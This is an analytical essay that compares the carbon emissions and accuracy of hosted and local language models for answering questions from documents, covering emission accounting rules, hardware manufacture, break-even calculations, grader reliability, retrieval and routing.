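In July 2026, the GHG Protocol's standards board asked its working group to develop several market-based approaches instead of one. The organisation is also merging its corporate standards with ISO 14064-1, the international standard for company emissions. It plans a public consultation on the combined standard in the second quarter of 2027 and publication in the fourth quarter of 2028 (GHG Protocol, 2026). Until then, the 2015 guidance applies, and annual matching remains acceptable.

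Some hourly data may appear sooner. The Science Based Targets initiative, which assesses companies' climate targets, has made hourly matching optional for now. But large electricity users will have to disclose how closely their clean power matches their consumption hour by hour, according to *New climate standards could expose gaps in corporate ‘100% renewable’ tariffs* (Wright, 2026). Google already tracks its clean power purchases with certificates that record the hour of generation, according to *A smarter way to track and buy clean energy* (Stauffer, 2026). Customers could use such data to check a provider's claim to run on clean power if the data covers the data centres that answer their queries.

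### Average and marginal emissions

Both accounting methods use average emissions factors, which divide the emissions from generating a quantity of electricity by that quantity. A marginal emissions factor instead measures how much emissions change when electricity demand rises or falls slightly.

A grid's average and marginal emission factors can differ widely. Suppose a grid gets 90% of its electricity from hydropower and nuclear plants, counted here as zero-emission, and 10% from gas at 450 gCO2e/kWh. The average factor is 45 gCO2e/kWh. If the hydropower and nuclear plants are already producing all they can, a gas plant supplies any extra demand, so the marginal factor is 450 gCO2e/kWh.

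This can reverse the result when a firm moves its questions from an API to its own machine. For example, a firm on the clean grid just described might replace the hosted model that uses 2.7 Wh per question with the uncompressed Llama 3.1 8B, which used 4.4 Wh in the worked example from *Climate Finance Bench*. The provider's grid averages 345 gCO2e/kWh, and gas plants respond to changes in demand there too.

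| Factor | Added locally (g) | Avoided at the provider (g) | Net change (g) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 4.4 Wh × 45 = 0.20 | 2.7 Wh × 345 = 0.93 | −0.73 |
| Marginal | 4.4 Wh × 450 = 1.98 | 2.7 Wh × 450 = 1.22 | +0.76 |

By average factors the move cuts emissions by 0.73 g per question, and by marginal factors it raises them by almost the same amount.

The argument for marginal emission factors is that the firm wants to know how its decision will change emissions. If the grid would have produced the same hydropower anyway, that hydropower does not reduce the emissions caused by adding a workstation.

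One argument against marginal factors is that nobody can observe them directly. Analysts have to model which power plant would have responded to a change in demand, and the answer changes by the hour. Over several years, steady demand also affects which plants companies build, so the gas plant that responds today may be a poor guide to long-term emissions. It is also uncertain how much energy the provider saves. When one customer leaves, the server still reads the model's weights for other customers and still idles at night, so the provider may save less than the average energy per query.

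The Greenhouse Gas Protocol keeps the two kinds of figure apart. Company inventories use averages, and a separate workstream is developing rules for reporting the effects of particular actions. According to ESG Today's *GHG Protocol Releases Draft Update to Framework for Reporting Scope 2 Emissions*, the organisation does this because mixing them would make inventories harder to compare. Under the proposed structure, a company would publish its physical emissions, its market-based emissions and the impact of its actions in three statements, without subtracting one from another.

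The same division applies here. Average factors are right for the firm's annual report, and marginal factors are better for deciding whether to move the queries, as long as the firm treats them as estimates. The choice of factor matters little when both machines are on similar grids, because the energy ratio determines the result. It matters most when the case for a local model depends on a clean local grid.

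### Emissions from making the hardware

Manufacturing adds little to the emissions of a query on a busy server. It makes up about 30% of Google's 0.03 g, but only 11% of the total if electricity emissions are calculated from the local grid's average rate (location-based accounting). Patterson similarly reports that operation accounts for 70% to 90% of the lifetime emissions of AI hardware. A 2021 paper had found that manufacturing and construction produce most of cloud companies' emissions. Patterson attributes the disagreement partly to renewable energy certificates, which lowered the electricity emissions in the companies' reports, and partly to those reports not spreading manufacturing emissions over the hardware's years of use.

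The SCI specification and *AOLO* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2025) both allocate manufacturing emissions by time. This suits a server that is busy day and night. For a workstation that an organisation buys for its pipeline, it is better to divide the machine's total manufacturing emissions by the number of questions it will answer over its lifetime.

The emissions-measurement company Scope3 publishes emission factors for individual components: 1.8 kg per square centimetre for an H100 chip, 1 kg per square centimetre for an older processor, 0.4 kg per gigabyte of memory and 0.018 kg per gigabyte of solid-state storage. The table applies these factors to a server and a workstation. The server has eight H100s, 256 GB of main memory and 32 TB of storage. The workstation has a 2 cm² graphics chip with 16 GB of its own memory, 64 GB of main memory and 2 TB of storage.

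| Component | Server (kg CO2e) | Workstation (kg CO2e) |
|---|---|---|
| Graphics chips | 117 | 4 |
| Graphics memory | 256 | 6 |
| Processor | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Main memory | 102 | 26 |
| Storage | 576 | 36 |
| Total | 1,053 | 73 |

Assume that both last four years. If the server answers one question per second on average, it answers 126 million in that time:

1,053,000 g ÷ 126 million ≈ 0.008 g per question

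If the workstation answers 20 questions on each of 250 working days a year, it answers 20,000:

73,000 g ÷ 20,000 ≈ 3.7 g per question

The workstation's share is more than 400 times the server's and five times the 0.70 g from the 4-bit Llama's electricity use. The workstation would have to answer about 100 questions per working day to bring its share down to 0.70 g. Long prompts narrow the gap slightly. Eight H100s need about 1.5 seconds to read a full retrieval prompt with a 100-billion-parameter model, so the server's share would be at least 0.013 g.

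Both totals are too low because they leave out circuit boards, cases, power supplies, assembly, transport and the data centre building. The factor for ordinary memory may also understate the emissions from making the stacked memory in an H100. These omissions matter more for the workstation, where each extra 20 kg of emissions adds a gram per question.

A clean grid does not reduce the workstation's share of hardware emissions. In Oslo, the 2 Wh of electricity would emit 0.02 g, but the hardware share would still be 3.7 g. An organisation in a hydropower region that buys a machine for occasional questions may therefore emit more than it would by using an API on an average grid.

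Using a laptop that the analyst already has for a few more seconds causes almost no extra manufacturing, because the firm would have bought it anyway. An inventory might still include a share of the laptop's manufacturing emissions for each question. If making the laptop emitted 200 kgCO2e and it lasts four years, allocating those emissions by time gives 0.007 g for the 4.36 seconds that the M1 laptop took per question. That is close to the 0.009 g from its electricity at 349 gCO2e/kWh.

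The exception is a firm that buys better laptops to run a model. By Scope3's factor, an extra 16 GB of memory adds 6.4 kg, or 0.32 g per question over 20,000 questions. Replacing a laptop early for the same reason would add far more.

### Scope 2 and Scope 3

The choice between hosted and local models also determines where the emissions appear in a company's carbon accounts. Scope 1 covers the fuel a company burns, Scope 2 the electricity and heat it buys, and Scope 3 everything else in its supply chain. Kim, Yoo and Chung (2025) explain in *Toward Sustainable Generative AI* that AI on a company's own machines normally falls under Scope 1 or 2, and outsourced cloud computing under Scope 3. An API query is therefore Scope 3 for the customer, while the provider reports the same electricity in its own Scope 2. A local model on a rented cloud GPU also counts as Scope 3, as does the manufacture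 of any workstation the company buys.

The table assumes a company whose 200 analysts each ask 20 questions a day, or a million a year in total. It uses 2 Wh per local question and 2.7 Wh per hosted one, with Google's 2024 carbon intensities for the provider, and leaves out hardware manufacture.

| Option and method | Scope 2 (kg CO2e per year) | Scope 3 (kg CO2e per year) |
|---|---|---|
| Local, location-based at 349 gCO2e/kWh | 698 | 0 |
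| Local, market-based, with certificates for all electricity | 0 | 0 |
| Hosted, provider's location-based intensity | 0 | 932 |
| Hosted, provider's market-based intensity | 0 | 254 |

The hosted option can look cleaner than it is because its electricity doesn't count toward the user's Scope 2 emissions. A company whose climate target covers only Scopes 1 and 2 would record a 698 kg saving from moving to the API, even if total emissions rose. Its Scope 3 figure may also be too low if it uses the provider's market-based number, or missing if the provider publishes nothing. Joshi writes that Anthropic has never disclosed energy or emissions data.

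A company that buys certificates can just as easily make the opposite error, reporting zero emissions for its own machines while calculating the API's emissions at the grid average or at CLEER's 640 gCO2e/kWh. The merged standard might allow a fairer comparison because, according to KPMG, it could extend market-based reporting beyond Scope 2.

Many companies estimate emissions from purchased services by multiplying what they spent by the industry's average emissions per unit of spending. A price rise looks like a rise in emissions, and a switch to a cheaper model looks like a cut, even if that model uses more energy. Watershed, which sells emissions-reporting software, proposes counting kilograms of emissions per million tokens instead. For retrieval pipelines, this works only with separate factors for input and output tokens. Applying a factor derived from chat to every token would greatly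 overstate the emissions of a 24,000-token prompt, because a model uses far less energy to process an input token than to generate an output token.

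## Whether the extra accuracy is worth the emissions

Mankour and colleagues claim that hosted models' emissions are disproportionate to their accuracy, and the published figures support this. In *Climate Finance Bench*, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave about 1.4 times as many correct answers as the 4-bit Llama and emitted 11.6 times as much carbon. But these ratios can't show that the large model is a bad choice.

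One problem with requiring accuracy to rise in proportion to emissions is that accuracy cannot exceed 100%. A model that gets 37.5% of questions right can improve at most 2.7-fold, so a flawless model that emitted three times as much would also fail. The standard can favour useless systems too. Guessing on a four-option test gets 25% right and emits almost nothing, so no model could match its ratio of accuracy to emissions. Yang and Armour (2026), in *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs*, avoid dividing scores by energy for this reason.

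The ratio also doesn't include the time it takes to correct a wrong answer. An analyst who is already reading the source may correct a wrong figure in seconds, but correcting it in a published filing could take weeks.

### Counting only output that is good enough

In life-cycle assessment, researchers compare products by the job they do, so a fair functional unit for paint is a wall covered to a given standard rather than a litre of paint. Wu, Hua and Ding (2025), in *Unveiling Environmental Impacts of Large Language Model Serving*, apply this idea to language models in a framework called FUEL. Their functional unit is a token from a response that meets a quality threshold, with the first token arriving within one second and later tokens at most 200 milliseconds apart.

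**emissions per functional unit = total emissions ÷ tokens that meet the limits**

Tokens from a response that isn't good enough count towards the emissions but not the output. Abkin and colleagues' measure for agents similarly includes failed attempts in the figure for completed tasks.

Wu and colleagues ran Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters on an H100. The models summarised news articles, and a separate model trained to predict human preferences scored the summaries. At one request per second and a low quality threshold, the 7-billion-parameter model emitted the least carbon per functional unit. At the highest threshold, the 32-billion-parameter model emitted the least, and the 7-billion-parameter model emitted more than 1.8 times as much. Above four requests per second, the 32-billion-parameter model was too slow to meet the speed limits, and the smaller models again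 had lower emissions per functional unit.

The pass rates seem to explain most of the result. The 7-billion-parameter model's scores averaged 11.1 and the 32-billion-parameter model's 15.6, with a standard deviation of about 6. If the scores followed a bell curve, about 28% of the small model's responses and 54% of the large one's would reach the top threshold of 15. The large model would pass nearly twice as often, so the two models' emissions per token, before any quality test, must have been fairly similar. This can happen when one powerful GPU serves a single request per second, because it draws a lot of power whichever model it runs. Emissions per token may differ far more between a laptop and a frontier model's servers.

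In the framework's results, AWQ's 4-bit format cut the 7-billion-parameter model's emissions by over 20% at one request per second but never reduced the 32-billion-parameter model's emissions. An older L40 GPU also emitted less than the H100 when there were few requests.

For questions about documents, emissions are better measured per correct answer than per token of output that people rate highly. However, this measure counts only the electricity wasted on wrong answers, not any other harm they cause.

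### Break-even in *Climate Finance Bench*

Taking the midpoints of the accuracy ranges under minimal retrieval, 37.5% for the small models and 52.5% for the hosted ones, the emissions per correct answer are:

- 4-bit Llama: 0.70 g ÷ 0.375 ≈ 1.9 g
- Claude 3.5 Sonnet: 8.15 g ÷ 0.525 ≈ 15.5 g

These averages are easy to misread. Nobody can get a correct answer to a particular question by spending 1.9 g on the small model, because asking it again will often produce the same mistake. An organisation choosing between the two models needs to know what each additional correct answer emits:

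(8.15 − 0.70) ÷ (0.525 − 0.375) ≈ 50 g

This is also the break-even point. The large model has lower total emissions only if correcting a wrong answer emits more than 50 g. At 349 gCO2e/kWh, 50 g corresponds to about 142 Wh, enough to run a 50-watt computer for almost three hours. Few corrections take that long, so on the study's figures the small model usually has lower total emissions. However, the break-even point depends on the midpoints used. It would be 75 g with an accuracy gap of 10 points and 37 g with a gap of 20 points.

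The hosted estimate matters much more, and 8.15 g is an upper bound, probably well above the true figure. The earlier estimate of 2.7 Wh for a hosted model reading a full retrieval prompt gives 0.94 g on the same grid, so 1 g is a reasonable alternative.

| Assumed hosted emissions (g per question) | Per correct answer (g) | Per additional correct answer (g) | Equivalent time on a 50 W computer |
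|---|---|---|---|
| 8.15, the study's estimate for Claude | 15.5 | 50 | 2 hours 50 minutes |
| 2.7, the rough lower figure for GPT-4o | 5.1 | 13 | 46 minutes |
| 1.0 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 7 minutes |

At 1 g per question, the two models have the same emissions per correct answer, and the large model reaches break-even if each error it prevents would have taken seven minutes to fix. Finding the right page in a report of several hundred pages can easily take that long.

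The analyst's computer time is only a rough measure of the emissions from human work. It leaves out emissions from the office, and including them would favour the large model. But an analyst who spends less time on corrections will probably use the computer for something else, so the electricity is not saved.

### How well Claude graded the answers

The accuracy figures also have a weakness, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet graded all the answers, including its own. Given the question and the reference answer, it labelled each pipeline's answer correct, incomplete or incorrect. Mankour and colleagues compared its labels with human labels on 330 answers.

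| Human label | Claude: incorrect | Claude: incomplete | Claude: correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect | 83 | 6 | 4 |
| Incomplete | 25 | 24 | 14 |
| Correct | 18 | 36 | 120 |

Claude chose the same label as the human grader for 227 answers, or 68.7%. If correct and incomplete count as the same label, agreement rises to 83.9%. Claude was stricter in most of the disagreements. It passed 120 of the 174 answers that the human grader considered correct, and it wrongly passed 18 of the other 156.

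Mankour and colleagues consider this strictness desirable because it makes the reported accuracies conservative. But it also shrinks the measured gap between models. Claude passed 69% of the correct answers and 11.5% of the wrong ones, so turning 100 wrong answers into right ones would raise the measured count by only about 57. If these rates hold for every model, a measured gap of 15 points implies a true gap of about 26. The break-even would then fall from 50 g to about 29 g with the study's hosted estimate, and from 2 g to 1.1 g with the lower one.

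The rates may differ between models. Claude's score would be inflated if Claude, as the grader, gave higher marks to answers in its own style. But this can't explain most of the gap, because GPT-4o scored in the same range under minimal retrieval and DeepSeek R1 came within two points of Claude under hybrid retrieval. Claude might still give higher marks to the style of large models in general. An organisation could check by having people grade about a hundred answers from each model without knowing which model wrote them.

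### Accuracy from better retrieval

Better retrieval can raise accuracy with hardly any extra emissions. Claude scored 54.8% with minimal retrieval. Adding keyword search raised its score to 59.1%, and reranking raised it to 62.1%, for a total gain of 24 correct answers out of 330. The prompt still had 12 chunks, so the language model's energy use should have changed little.

By the earlier estimate, a small reranker uses about 0.014 Wh to read 12 full chunks on an H100, which emits about 0.005 g. This comes to less than 0.1 g per extra correct answer. Even on hardware ten times less efficient, the figure would be far below the lower estimate of 2 g for switching to a hosted model.

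One upgrade, converting the PDFs to HTML to preserve their tables, lowered the score to 57.3%, probably because the extra tags added noise. A local pipeline may also gain less from upgrades, since hybrid retrieval can hurt small or heavily quantized models. If each model uses the retrieval that suits it, Claude scores 62.1% and the 4-bit Llama 37.5%, and the break-even falls to 30 g, or to 1.2 g if a hosted question emits 1 g.

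In Mankour and colleagues' results, replacing a small model with Claude or GPT-4o added about 15 points with the same retrieval method, while better retrieval added about seven. This only partly supports their conclusion that smarter retrieval offers larger gains than larger models do. Improving retrieval is the better first step because it emits so little, but it was not a substitute for a larger model here.

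*Verbal-R3* (2026) found a similar pattern in a different pipeline. Adding a reranker raised the average F1 score by 3.13% and computation by 13.8%. Moving from a 3-billion-parameter model to a 7-billion-parameter one raised F1 by 8.18% and computation by about 133%. The reranker therefore needed roughly a quarter as much extra computation for each 1% gain in F1.

Reranking can also let the pipeline send less text to the model. In *RAGMark*, this cut the energy used by the GPU running an 8-billion-parameter model from 157.5 to 75.5 joules per question, while word overlap with the reference answers hardly changed. The reranker ran on a separate GPU and took at most 24 milliseconds, so its energy use would offset only a small part of the saving.

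Reranking documents with a large language model can take far more energy than generating the answer. In *Active Learning of Approximate LLM Ranking for Energy-Efficient Retrieval of Long Queries* (2026), using a DeepSeek model to judge all the candidate documents took 12.9 megajoules (3.6 kWh) per query. A method that judged only 50 documents used 1.7% as much energy and reached 74% of the precision. That is still about 60 Wh, more than 20 times the estimate for a hosted model to answer from a full retrieval prompt.

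### Whether small models use the text they receive

Pandey's March 2026 result seems to undermine the case for small local models. Given passages containing the answers, a 4-bit Qwen2.5 7B correctly answered 14.6% of the questions it could not answer without them. But the passages also led it to miss questions it had answered correctly unaided, and it got only 58.4% of those right. Pandey combines the two effects into a net gain of 4.2 points.

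The scoring counted an answer as correct only if it matched the reference exactly, apart from capital letters, articles and punctuation. "The Eiffel Tower was constructed between 1887 and 1889" would be marked wrong if the reference was "1889". Accepting such answers raises the 14.6% to about 21%, which is still poor.

The choice of passages is a more serious problem. Pandey searched about 2% of English Wikipedia, sampled by article title, for any passage that contained the text of the reference answer. A random sample of that size should include the article that explains the answer for only about one question in 50, but the search found a match for 756 of the 1,000 questions. Many of these passages probably mention the right name or date in an unrelated context. For example, a passage that only mentions Denmark does not help a model work out where the Jutland Peninsula is. A model is right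 to refuse to answer from such a passage, but refusals counted as failures and made up 24% of the 7-billion-parameter model's total.

Pandey acknowledges that some matches may be incidental and reports that removing the lowest-scoring 15% of passages made little difference. But if most matches are incidental, removing 15% would not fix the problem. The study also did not test a large model on the same passages, so it can't show how much of the failure comes from model size.

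The laptop test by Zerhoudi and colleagues, published in June 2026, used the same 7-billion-parameter model but also included a hosted one. Its passages came from a collection chosen to include those relevant to the questions. The table adds the other local models and a stricter measure, an exact match with the reference answer.

| Model | Exact match | Contains the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 2.0% | 51.3% |
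| Qwen2.5 3B | 1.0% | 52.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.7% | 56.0% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 4.3% | 10.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini (hosted) | 0.7% | 60.0% |

Gemma ranks first and GPT-4o-mini ties for last under exact match, but the order reverses under the looser measure. Zerhoudi and colleagues consider the looser measure closer to what users experience, because the models write sentences while the references are bare names and dates. It can be too generous, since it would also count a reply that lists several candidates.

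They estimate that a query uses 0.4 Wh on the hosted model and 0.027 Wh on the laptop, so the four-point accuracy gap gives a break-even of (0.4 − 0.027) ÷ 0.04 ≈ 9.3 Wh per extra correct answer, which a 50-watt computer uses in about 11 minutes. But the gap is too small to be sure of, and if the local model is just as accurate, the hosted model's extra emissions bring no gain in accuracy.

The test suggests that small models can use short, relevant passages to answer simple factual questions. Zerhoudi and colleagues warn that the gap may be larger for long answers and long prompts. Their warning fits the 15-point gap in *Climate Finance Bench*, where prompts ran to thousands of tokens and answers could depend on several pages. Size can also matter among local models. *RAGnaroX* (2026) tested a local assistant for answering questions from documents, and Qwen3 14B clearly outperformed Qwen3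 4B on a multilingual test.

### Accuracy and energy among the models of 2026

Yang and Armour show that more accuracy often does not require more energy, although all these break-even calculations assume that it does. They measured the GPU energy of 86 open models on seven benchmarks, with servers kept fully busy. In their main comparison, 61 of 82 configurations used more energy than another that scored at least as well, typically 2.6 to 4.8 times as much.

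In the most extreme case, IBM's Granite 4.2 30B with thinking on scored 77.6 and used 27 times as much energy as Google's Gemma 4 26B without thinking, which scored 79.5. An organisation using the Granite model could switch to Gemma and get a higher score with less energy. The last few points of accuracy, however, took a lot of energy. In each of three hardware classes, a model without thinking came within five points of the top score using a sixth to a quarter of the energy.

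The benchmarks covered subjects such as mathematics, science and coding, and did not use retrieved documents. Still, the results are a reason to compare several models of each size before concluding that only a much larger one is accurate enough.

Vals AI, a company that tests models on professional tasks, reached a similar conclusion using estimates instead of measurements. *Vals Environmental Impacts Report* (Fowler, Almatov and Fein, 2026) compared open models on long tasks from fields such as finance, law and healthcare. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored highest, at 57%. DeepSeek V4 Flash scored four points lower and used about a twentieth of the energy per task, based on the report's comparison with charging a laptop. In a separate ten-turn conversation, DeepSeek V4 Flash used an estimated 10.5 Wh and Kimi K3 an estimated 169.5 Wh, about 16 times as much.

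The report estimates that a full run of 2,157 tasks with Kimi K3 uses as much electricity as an average US home does in a month. That is roughly 900 kWh, or 0.4 kWh per task. If DeepSeek V4 Flash used no energy, each additional success with Kimi K3 would take about 0.4 ÷ 0.04 = 10 kWh, enough to run a 50-watt computer for 200 hours. On these figures, the emissions avoided by having fewer failed tasks to fix make it very hard to justify the extra four points.

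The estimates come from EcoLogits and assume 16-bit weights, so they are probably too high for models that providers run at lower precision. They also exclude input tokens, so they are a better guide to tasks with long outputs than to questions about documents.

The accuracy gap had closed a week later, when Vals AI (2026) reported scores of 57.86% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and 57.81% for Kimi K3. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash cost $0.30 per test, compared with $6.47 for Kimi K3, and took less than half the time. Price is a poor guide to energy use, though. Fowler and colleagues found that Kimi K3 cost almost 15 times as much per output token as DeepSeek V4 Pro but had roughly the same environmental footprint.

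### Sending only the hard questions to a large model

An organisation can send easy questions to a small model and hard ones to a large one. Mankour and colleagues plan to add this kind of routing to their pipeline.

Saad-Falcon and colleagues simulated a day of 80.2 million questions. A router sent each question either to one of four local models with 4 to 20 billion parameters, running on an Apple M4 Max, or to Qwen3-235B on an H200. The saving depended on how often the router chose correctly.

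| Router | Energy saved compared with sending everything to the large model |
|---|---|
| Always right | 80.4% |
| Right 80% of the time | 64.3% |
| Right 60% of the time | 48.4% |

The figures in the lower rows are almost exactly 80% and 60% of those in the top row because Saad-Falcon and colleagues explicitly assume that misrouted questions go to the large model. Routing mistakes in the simulation therefore waste energy but never lower accuracy. A real router will also send some hard questions to a small model, and any bad answers will reach the user unless something detects them.

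The savings also imply that local answers use almost no energy. The perfect router sent 80.7% of the questions to local models. If all questions took similar energy on the server, saving 80.4% would mean that a local answer used less than 1% as much as a hosted one. This is hard to believe, because only the server benefited from batching. If a local answer used a fifth as much as a hosted one, the perfect router would save about 65% and the 80% router about 52%.

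A good router needs data on both accuracy and energy, because a model's size doesn't reliably predict either. In *Measured Joules, Learned Routes*, Siddiqui, Rojas and colleagues (2026) ran nine local models on the same questions and recorded whether each answer was right and how much GPU energy it used. On one arithmetic problem, a model with half a billion parameters answered correctly using 82 joules, while Llama 3.1 8B used 638 joules and answered incorrectly. A small language model trained on these records as a router matched an earlier router's accuracy while using 23% less energy. Across the routers they tested, energy use rose sharply once accuracy passed about 60%.

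Document questions leave less room for savings because small models answer fewer of them correctly, about 37.5% in *Climate Finance Bench*. The table applies that figure to a perfect router that reads only the question, and to a setup that runs the 4-bit Llama first and passes every question it gets wrong to a larger model.

| Strategy | Emissions if a hosted question emits 8.15 g (g) | Emissions if it emits 1 g (g) |
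|---|---|---|
| Everything to the hosted model | 8.15 | 1.00 |
| Perfect router | 5.36 | 0.89 |
| Small model first, then hosted model | 5.79 | 1.33 |

At the lower hosted estimate, even perfect routing cuts emissions by only 11%. Trying the small model first raises them by a third, because both models must process the long prompt whenever the small one fails. Routing is more promising for a pipeline with many simple lookups, or one whose small model emits much less than 0.70 g per question.

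### Costly errors and human review

Pricing carbon makes the strongest case for the large model. At $200 per tonne, emitting 50 g, the study's upper estimate for each error prevented, costs one cent. An analyst paid $60 an hour earns that in 0.6 seconds. The large model's emissions are therefore worth paying for if each error it prevents would otherwise take up more than a second of someone's time. This calculation excludes API fees and hardware costs.

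An organisation with a fixed emissions target may not accept a price on emissions as the test, but it can compare ways to meet the target. If it asks a million questions a year, choosing the 4-bit Llama over Claude would avoid about 7.5 tonnes of emissions by the study's figures, or about 0.3 tonnes if a hosted question emits 1 g. It would also get 150,000 fewer correct answers. It could probably cut 7.5 tonnes in a less damaging way, such as by replacing a few flights.

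The small model is easier to justify when people check every answer against the source. Mankour and colleagues say that even their best system needs this check, because an error rate of 25% to 30% is too high for regulatory disclosure or portfolio decisions. They expect an experienced analyst to confirm or override an answer in a few seconds if the retrieved passages appear next to it. If an override takes 30 seconds on a 50-watt computer, it emits about 0.15 g, well below even the 2 g break-even, so the small model has lower total emissions. When the retrieved passages do not contain the answer, the analyst has to search the report with either model.

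This works only if reviewers catch the mistakes. If they catch 90%, about six wrong answers per 100 questions would get past them with the small model and five with the large one. That difference is small for a first draft, but over a million questions the small model would leave 15,000 more undetected errors. A bank that uses the answers in lending decisions would have good reason to avoid those extra errors, but they would matter very little to an analyst who only wants to know which pages to read.
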